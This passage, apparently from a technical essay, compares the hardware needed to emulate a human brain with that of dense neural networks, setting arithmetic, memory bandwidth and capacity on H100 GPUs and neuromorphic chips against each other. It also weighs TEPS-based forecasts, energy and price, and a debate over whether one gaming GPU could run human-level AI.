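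The chip's 478-fold speed-up over the A100 must mean either that the A100 was running far below its peak of 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s or that the chip's method needs much less arithmetic. To do 478 times that peak at its clock speed of 50 megahertz, the chip would need about 180 million operations in every cycle. Its arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres, which would leave each operation a square 39 nanometres wide, too small for even one memory cell made with the chip's 40-nanometre process.

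### Fast memory holds few synapses

The kind of memory that fits beside a processor takes up much more silicon per bit than the kind in separate memory chips. Schöfmann and colleagues needed four IPUs to hold PD14's 300 million synapses, or 75 million per chip. A human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore take

10¹⁴ / (7.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 million IPUs

and ten times as many if it has 10¹⁵. At the power they drew while running PD14, about 72 watts each, 1.3 million IPUs would use nearly 100 megawatts.

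The table compares this with other chips. For SpiNNaker 2 and the H100, it assumes 7 bytes per synapse and no memory for anything else.

| Chip | Synapses per chip | Chips for 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | 131,072 | 760 million |
| Loihi 2, as used for the fly | 1.25 million | 80 million |
| SpiNNaker 2, memory beside the cores | 2.8 million | 36 million |
| IPU, as used for PD14 | 75 million | 1.3 million |
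| Loihi 2, at Hala Point's rating | 111 million | 900,000 |
| SpiNNaker 2, external memory | 290 million | 350,000 |
| H100 | 11 billion | 8,750 |

These chips differ greatly in size, power and price, so the last column isn't a ranking by cost. For example, a Loihi 2 chip in Hala Point uses at most about 2 watts. The fly simulation also left 44% of its synaptic memory empty, because the programs that send out spikes reached their maximum size first.

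In return, the much larger machines offer speed, which a real-time emulation may not need. If neurons average 1 spike per second, an H100 with its memory full of synapses needs only about a twentieth of its bandwidth to run in real time. Fast local memory is much more valuable to someone who wants to simulate years of learning in weeks, or whose network is small enough to fit on a few chips.

### Is the mismatch an accident of investment?

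In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Gonzalez and colleagues, several of whom work for the SpiNNaker 2 supplier SpiNNcloud, apply the argument to spiking networks. Dense networks perform well, so companies invest in chips for them, which makes dense networks perform even better and attracts more investment. Gonzalez and colleagues ask what other combinations of algorithms and hardware could do with the same decades of improvement. On this view, much of the hardware gap between spiking and dense computation reflects what chip buyers have wanted so far.

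Some evidence suggests that hardware built for spikes helps. The first SpiNNaker ran PD14 in real time on chips made with a 130-nanometre process, and Senk and colleagues find it competitive with conventional processors made with processes ten times finer. They project that dedicated designs on modern processes could run PD14 100 times faster than real time, while CPUs and GPUs would have difficulty exceeding 10 times. The projection assumes that speed grows with the number of transistors on a chip and that power per unit of area stays constant. Senk and colleagues acknowledge that the power assumption has held less and less well since the 65-nanometre generation. When they plot speed against energy instead, the results are ordered by year of publication, with no clear separation between dedicated and conventional hardware.

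Loihi 2's difficulties with the fly also look partly fixable. Wang and colleagues suggest adding one more level of indexing, so that a core could receive a single message and still share its stored weights. Xu, Boone and Li (2025), who designed the spiking accelerator *SpikeX*, say that researchers have put far less effort into hardware for spiking networks than for conventional ones.

The opposing view is that moving and storing scattered data takes a lot of resources on any chip. Gonzalez and colleagues themselves note that bandwidth has grown far more slowly than peak FLOP/s. Demand for AI can't fully explain this gap, because AI companies also want more bandwidth and would pay for it. Xu and colleagues say that purely neuromorphic chips such as TrueNorth and Loihi fall short when a network's weights don't all fit on the hardware. The fastest PD14 simulation runs on the IPU, which Graphcore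 designed mainly for machine learning. Putting memory beside the cores seems to have mattered more there than circuits made for spikes.

SpikeX reduces data movement by collecting a neuron's input spikes over several time steps and fetching each weight once for all of them, much as dense networks reuse weights. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this and their other optimisations reduced the product of energy and running time by a factor of 15 to 151. The method suits image classifiers, in which one layer can finish many time steps before the next layer starts. In a brain, neurons feed back to each other, so a simulator can process together only the time steps that fit within the shortest delay between neurons. That would be 18 steps of 0.1 milliseconds in the fly model but a single step in PD14.

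Investment would probably help most with the idle arithmetic units. A company designing a chip for emulation could leave out the matrix units and use the silicon for memory and routers. The company would still need enough memory for every synapse, and spikes would still have to travel between thousands of chips. Current investment may even make storage easier for emulation, because large language models also need a lot of memory, and their developers are paying to put more of it on each GPU.

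## How large is the gap when both sides are costed on the same machine?

Simulating 86 billion simple neurons in real time takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and about 9,000 H100 GPUs. A dense network that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs about 300 H100s to serve one user, but only about one per user if it serves a thousand at once. The operation counts are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference comes from memory.

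### The emulation

The machine is again the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. Its peak speed is 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on its ordinary circuits and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on its matrix units. NVIDIA advertises twice the matrix figure, but according to a footnote in its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), the higher figure applies only to work with the right kind of sparsity, which most dense networks lack.

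Suppose the emulation has these properties:

- It has 8.6 × 10¹⁰ leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, whose weights never change.
- Neurons average 1 spike per second, and the program runs in real time with steps of 1 millisecond.
- Updating a neuron takes 8 FLOPs and delivering a spike across one synapse takes 1, as in the earlier count for PD14.
- Each synapse takes up 7 bytes, and each synaptic event moves 15 bytes.
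- Each neuron update moves 24 bytes. The program reads and rewrites a voltage and a current (16 bytes), then reads and clears one slot of the input buffer (8 bytes).
- Each neuron has a buffer of 60 slots, at 4 bytes each.
- The GPUs reach their full peak and bandwidth, and exchanging spikes between them takes no time.

There are 8.6 × 10¹³ neuron updates and 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, so the three requirements are

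arithmetic: 8 × 8.6 × 10¹³ + 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 12 H100s

bandwidth: 24 × 8.6 × 10¹³ + 15 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second, or 1,060 H100s

capacity: 7 × 10¹⁴ + 248 × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 9,000 H100s

The machine has to meet all three requirements, so it needs 9,000 GPUs. They would use about 12% of their bandwidth and 0.13% of their ordinary peak FLOP/s. The emulation can't use the matrix units, so dividing its FLOP/s by their peak would wrongly suggest that a single H100 is enough.

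The last assumption is the most generous. Each neuron has about 1,160 outgoing synapses, and if their targets were spread randomly across the 9,000 GPUs, every spike would have to reach nearly 1,100 of them. Identifying which of 86 billion neurons fired takes 5 bytes, so each GPU would receive about 52 gigabytes per second. The H100's connection to the rest of its computer carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Real brains have many short connections, which would reduce this traffic, but small messages use links inefficiently.

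A real program might fall far short of this. The Digital Twin Brain, with half as many synapses on 14,012 older GPUs, took at least 65 seconds to simulate one second. The 9,000 H100s are therefore the minimum for holding the brain, and they might not run it in real time.

### The dense network

For the functional anchor, take Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and suppose that a dense network does all of it. Nobody knows whether such a network could match a brain, and the estimate doesn't say how many weights it would have. A network with 500 billion weights that uses all of them once per millisecond would fit:

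2 × 5 × 10¹¹ weights × 1,000 passes per second = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

At 2 bytes each, the network's weights take up a terabyte, which needs the memory of 13 H100s. With one user, the chips must read all the weights 1,000 times per second, which takes the memory bandwidth of 300 H100s, though one H100 could do the arithmetic.

With 1,000 users, the total arithmetic rises to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which takes 1,010 H100s running at peak. Memory traffic grows much less than arithmetic because the chips still read each weight only once per pass. If the layers are 4,096 numbers wide, this traffic, including the users' inputs and results, takes the bandwidth of about 450 H100s. The 1,010 chips also have room for nearly 80 gigabytes of conversation records per user.

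| H100s required | By arithmetic | By bandwidth | By capacity | Largest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 12 | 1,060 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Dense network with one user, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 300 | 13 | 300 |
| Dense network with 1,000 users, per user, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 0.45 | 0.01 plus records | 1 |

The nominal gap is about 0.8 in both comparisons, because the emulation does slightly less arithmetic. The real gap is 30 when the dense network has one user and 9,000 when it has a thousand. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, each of the thousand users would need 2.5 H100s, which reduces the second gap to 3,600.

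Batching the dense network but not the emulation is arguably unfair. Identical copies of the emulation with fixed weights could share their stored synapses, and about 11 copies would fit on 11,700 H100s before bandwidth became the limit. Each copy would then need about 1,060 H100s, or 400 to 1,000 times as many as one user of the batched network needs.

The gap also depends on the choice of network. A larger, slower one with 50 trillion weights would do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 10 passes per second. Its weights would fill 1,250 H100s, so with one user the emulation would need only about 7 times as many H100s as the network. To do the same FLOP/s at one pass per second, a network would need 500 trillion weights and 12,500 H100s, more than the emulation needs. A thousand users could still share either network, and each user's share would be about 1 H100 for the smaller network or 13 for the larger.

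### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption about the emulation at a time. The last column gives the number of H100s per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For the dense network, this ratio would be 300 with one user and 1 with a thousand users.

| Emulation | FLOP/s | H100s by arithmetic | By bandwidth | By capacity | H100s per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ | 12 | 1,060 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
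| 0.1 spikes per second | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ | 10 | 660 | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| 10 spikes per second | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 25 | 5,100 | 9,000 | 5,300 |
| 0.1 ms steps | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | 6,600 | 11,300 | 1,600 |
| 1 byte per synapse | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ | 12 | 880 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 16 bytes per synapse | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ | 12 | 1,330 | 20,300 | 26,000 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7,700 | 4,800 | 9,100 | 18 |
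| Reconstructed rat-cortex neurons | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 11 million | 800 million | 3 million | 1,100 |

Changing the firing rate from 0.1 to 10 spikes per second doesn't affect the size of the machine, because a silent synapse takes up as much memory as a busy one. Bandwidth determines the size instead of memory capacity only above about 19 spikes per second, or about 2 if the targets are so scattered that each event moves 135 bytes. Above that point, the hardware requirement grows with activity. According to Lu and colleagues' survey, IBM's 2009 simulation of a cat-sized cortex took 643 seconds to simulate one second for each spike per second of average firing rate.

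The assumption of 7 bytes per synapse matters most for simple neurons, and it is probably too low. Two of those bytes identify the target neuron, which is enough for 65,536 neurons, but each H100 here would hold over 9 million, so a third byte is needed. With random connections, most synapses on a GPU would also come from different source neurons, so each would need its own index entry. Adding 5 bytes for the source brings the total to 13. IBM's machine had about 16 bytes of memory per synapse.

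One byte would be enough to store the weight alone, but the program would then have to compute the targets and delays. If it regenerates the weights too, it can't copy a particular brain, but capacity is no longer the limit, and the emulation needs about 850 H100s for bandwidth. A small machine can then run a large network slowly. NVIDIA describes a simulation of this kind that took about eight minutes per simulated second.

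A neuron with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments takes about 6,000 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, or 1,200 per compartment. The program can advance the neuron through ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds while its data is on the chip, and exchange spikes only once per millisecond. Arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity then each require between 4,800 and 9,100 H100s, so FLOP/s predicts the size of the machine to within a factor of two. If the program instead fetched the neuron's data at every step, bandwidth would require about 42,000 H100s.

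Adding detail narrows the gap only up to a point. The last row scales up Cremonesi and Schürmann's Reconstructed model, in which simulating each neuron takes 2.9 megabytes of memory and moves 31 gigabytes of data per simulated second. That is too much data to keep close to the arithmetic units, so supplying the bandwidth takes about 70 times as many H100s as supplying the arithmetic. For neurons of this kind, an estimate based on FLOP/s would be too low by a fairly stable factor, because arithmetic and data traffic grow together.

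The gap also narrows if chips have more memory. The largest GPUs of 2025 have 288 gigabytes each, and about 2,500 of them would hold the simple emulation. With that many GPUs, the emulation would be much closer to the bandwidth limit.

### Updating every synapse

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing resources needed to emulate a human brain with either a simpler model that has integrate-and-fire neurons or a more complex one that has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses whose strength changes briefly after each spike. Their basic estimates assume the emulation updates everything at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. They conclude that the complex version would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s.

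They also give a second set of estimates, in which synapses require computation only when a spike arrives. The total falls by several orders of magnitude, even in the complex version, where neurons still update at every step. They caution that the reduction could be smaller in large networks with many spikes, because tracking events also takes computation.

For the simple emulation above, updating every synapse once per millisecond would raise the count to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Just reading 7 bytes for each synapse would then take 7 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second, the combined memory bandwidth of 209,000 H100s. That is about 2,100 H100s per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, compared with 11,000 for the event-driven version. Updating every synapse therefore seems to use the hardware five times better by this ratio, even though it takes 23 times as many GPUs to do the same job.

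Zanichelli and colleagues compare their estimates with peak performance at 16-bit precision, and they put Colossus at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s in theory. The cluster can reach nearly that figure with its matrix units, but its ordinary 32-bit circuits reach only about 6.7 × 10¹⁸. As a guide to feasibility, the chart therefore overstates Colossus's capacity about fifteenfold, or about sevenfold if the simulation can use 16-bit arithmetic on the ordinary circuits. Their memory comparison doesn't have this problem, and they warn that bandwidth, links and utilisation could change the result.

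### Counting connections crossed per second

If moving data is the main difficulty, a measure of communication might be a better unit than FLOP/s. One such measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS), from the Graph 500 supercomputer benchmark. The computer builds a large random network of points and links, then searches outwards from each of 64 starting points until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links (edges) it follows per second.

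A brain can't run this benchmark, but it is a network of neurons joined by synapses. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) therefore counts a spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge, which makes TEPS the same as synaptic events per second. As Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, explains, the inputs are 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

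1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best score at the time was 2.3 × 10¹³, from the supercomputer Sequoia. The brain was therefore between about as fast as Sequoia and thirty times faster.

TEPS is a reasonable measure for emulation because following links through a large random network, much like delivering spikes, involves scattered memory accesses and little arithmetic. AI Impacts also argues that it is easier to estimate how much brains communicate than how much they compute, because spikes carry most long-distance signals and we know roughly how many there are. It treats the figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate neurons, connections and firing.

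But a computer with enough TEPS might still be unable to run the simulation, which must also update neurons and meet a deadline every millisecond. The benchmark doesn't test either. Its networks also have fewer links than the brain has synapses. The largest had 2.2 × 10¹² points, about twenty times the number of neurons in the brain, but each point had only 32 links on average. That makes about 3.5 × 10¹³ links, a fifth to a ninth of the number of synapses AI Impacts assumes. AI Impacts expects the number of links per point to make little difference to speed, which seems reasonable, but the total number of links matters most for memory because the machine has to store them all.

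In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts converts the brain's TEPS to between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by assuming that brains have the same ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS as existing computers, about 500. The result appears alongside other brain estimates, but it is the FLOP/s that a computer with the brain's TEPS would typically have, not a count of operations in the brain.

The measured simulations show how unstable that ratio is:

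| Simulation | Peak FLOP/s | Synaptic events per second | Peak FLOP/s for each event per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD14, RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 24,000 |
| PD14, four IPUs | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 16,000 |
| PD14, eight IPUs | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 47,000 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 7 spikes per second | 1.26 × 10¹⁷ | 5.1 × 10¹² | 24,000 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 30 spikes per second | 1.26 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 10,000 |

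These ratios are 20 to 90 times higher than the one AI Impacts used. With the RTX 4090's ratio, the brain estimate would be 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Part of the difference comes from comparing a graph search with a simulation, but the ratio also triples when the same program moves from four IPUs to eight.

The ratio also changes over time. If TEPS grows as fast as the bandwidth of links between chips, the growth rates given earlier imply that the ratio rises about 50-fold per decade. Converting with computers a decade newer would then give an estimate about 50 times higher, in FLOP/s, for the same brain. Carlsmith mentions communication as one way of estimating the brain's computation but says he hasn't vetted the results.

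### Bytes, energy and money

The next table shows the three cases from the first comparison in several units. The power figures are based on every H100 drawing its maximum of 700 watts, and the prices are based on $2 per GPU per hour. For the dense network, using one weight for one user counts as crossing one edge.

| | Emulation | Dense network, one user | Dense network, per user of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
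| FLOP/s | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Edges crossed per second | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes moved per second | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Bytes stored | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 10⁹ plus records |
| H100s | 9,000 | 300 | 1 |
| Maximum power | 6.3 megawatts | 210 kilowatts | 0.7 kilowatts |
| Price per hour | $18,000 | $600 | $2 |

The emulation is the smallest job by both FLOP/s and TEPS. TEPS is the worse measure because it counts five times as many edge traversals for the dense network and doesn't account for how regular that network's memory accesses are.

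Bytes moved per second ranks the three cases correctly but understates the gap between the emulation and the single-user network. The emulation moves only 3.6 times as many bytes per second but needs 30 times as many GPUs, because it runs out of memory capacity before bandwidth. Bytes stored overstates the gap, at 720 times, because the single-user network needs most of its GPUs for their bandwidth. An estimate that gave FLOP/s, bytes per second and bytes stored would be enough to repeat the calculation on another GPU, except for communication time.

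People often convert FLOP/s into watts using a computer's advertised efficiency, and the result can depend heavily on which efficiency they choose. At the peak rate of an H100's matrix units, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 0.7 kilowatts, while on the H100's ordinary circuits it takes about 10 kilowatts. The IPUs that ran PD14 used about 12.6 joules per simulated second for 7.1 × 10⁹ useful FLOPs, and at that efficiency 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 1.8 megawatts.

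Measured energy per synaptic event is a safer starting point for emulation. At the IPUs' 13 nanojoules, 10¹⁴ events per second would take 1.3 megawatts. PD14 is a reasonable guide because it has about 0.8 neuron updates per synaptic event, close to the emulation's 0.86. The 1.3 megawatts is still optimistic, since it covers only the chips, and a much larger machine would spend more energy on communication. It is lower than the table's 6.3 megawatts partly because idle H100s wouldn't draw their maximum power.

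A price comparison covers memory, networks and everything else a buyer needs, but it is only possible if someone has designed a suitable machine. The price per FLOP/s alone varies a lot between machines. By Carlsmith's figures, the supercomputer Fugaku, at about $1 billion for 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, cost 25 times as much per FLOP/s as a V100 did in 2020. Fugaku's price included development, and its designers were also paying for things other than peak speed at low precision.

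In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that brain-level TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. It expected the price to fall below $100 per hour within seven to fourteen years, based on a rough guess that TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years. Grace noted that this was slightly later than the dates implied by Moravec's and Kurzweil's FLOP/s estimates.

At the 2015 price of $0.26 per hour for a billion TEPS, the emulation's 10¹⁴ TEPS would have cost $26,000 per hour. On AI Impacts' trend, it would cost about $46 per hour in 2026. The H100s cost $18,000 per hour, or about $2,100 if we count only the share that bandwidth requires. This suggests that forecasts based on TEPS can also be too optimistic about emulation, mainly because they leave out memory capacity. It isn't a clean test of the forecast, though, because simulating a brain is harder than searching a graph.

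### Could a gaming PC run a human-level AI?

In an online debate about the hardware needed for human-level AI, both sides accepted that the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and at most about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. They disagreed about whether a single gaming graphics card would therefore be enough.

The argument for the gaming card is that if a synaptic event counts as about 1 FLOP, the brain does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the RTX 4090's peak of 8.3 × 10¹³. An AI programmer also wouldn't have to copy the synapses one by one. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

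The reply is that the card would run out of bandwidth. A dense network serving one user moves about 1 byte per FLOP, so a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need to move 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The 4090 can move 10¹², so the model would need about 100 cards. If this reply is about emulating the synapses, it understates the problem. At 15 bytes per event, the spikes alone would take the bandwidth of 1,500 cards. Storing the synapses at 7 bytes each would take about 29,000 cards, at 24 gigabytes per card.

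The defender of the gaming card answers that a brain holds far less useful information than its number of synapses suggests. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also contains, such as grammar and facts. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes and contain 100 times as many such facts as any person knows, so that tenth might hold about 1 gigabyte and the whole cortex about 10. Saving 100 bits per second for 25 years would also produce about 10 gigabytes. A 4090 could read all of that 100 times per second, and a person uses only a little of what they know at any moment. The defender later conceded that the total might be 100 gigabytes, which wouldn't fit on the card without further compression.

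One possible reason the brain would use 10¹⁴ synapses to store so little is that it has to learn the same thing many times. In the visual cortex, many separate patches each have to learn to detect edges in their own part of the visual field, whereas an artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

The bandwidth side's best reply is that the amount of information in a system doesn't determine how large an efficient version has to be. Working out the colour of one point in a three-dimensional scene may require every number in a heavily compressed description, but only a few entries in a larger description organised as a tree. The brain may similarly use many synapses so it can activate only a few of them at a time. A large network may also learn more from each example, which would help explain why people need so much less text than language models. Other critics added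 that the 10-gigabyte estimate is circular because it assumes a language model already stores everything the corresponding part of the cortex needs.

The defender's best answer is that if the extra synapses saved computation, the brain should do more thinking per FLOP than a language model. A tenth of the cortex uses roughly 3 × 10¹² FLOPs in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. The defender counted about 3 × 10¹¹ for running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once. The critic preferred 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and thought the brain might use as little as 3 × 10¹¹, which would make the two about equal. Neither comparison shows a large advantage for the brain, but both treat one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought, and nobody has a good way to check that.

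I think the bandwidth side is right about emulation and the gaming-card side may be right about AI. A copy of a particular brain has to preserve its connections, and nobody knows how to compress 700 terabytes of synapses into 10 gigabytes of knowledge without losing the person's abilities. An AI system only has to do the tasks, and it may need far fewer weights than a brain has synapses. The 500-billion-weight network above takes a terabyte, which is 100 times the defender's 10-gigabyte estimate and about 1/700 of the emulation's memory.

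At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the defender's 10-gigabyte model would fit on one H100, while the brain's synapses would fill 8,750 H100s. The two sides nearly agree about FLOP/s, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how many bytes a mind needs and how often it has to read them.
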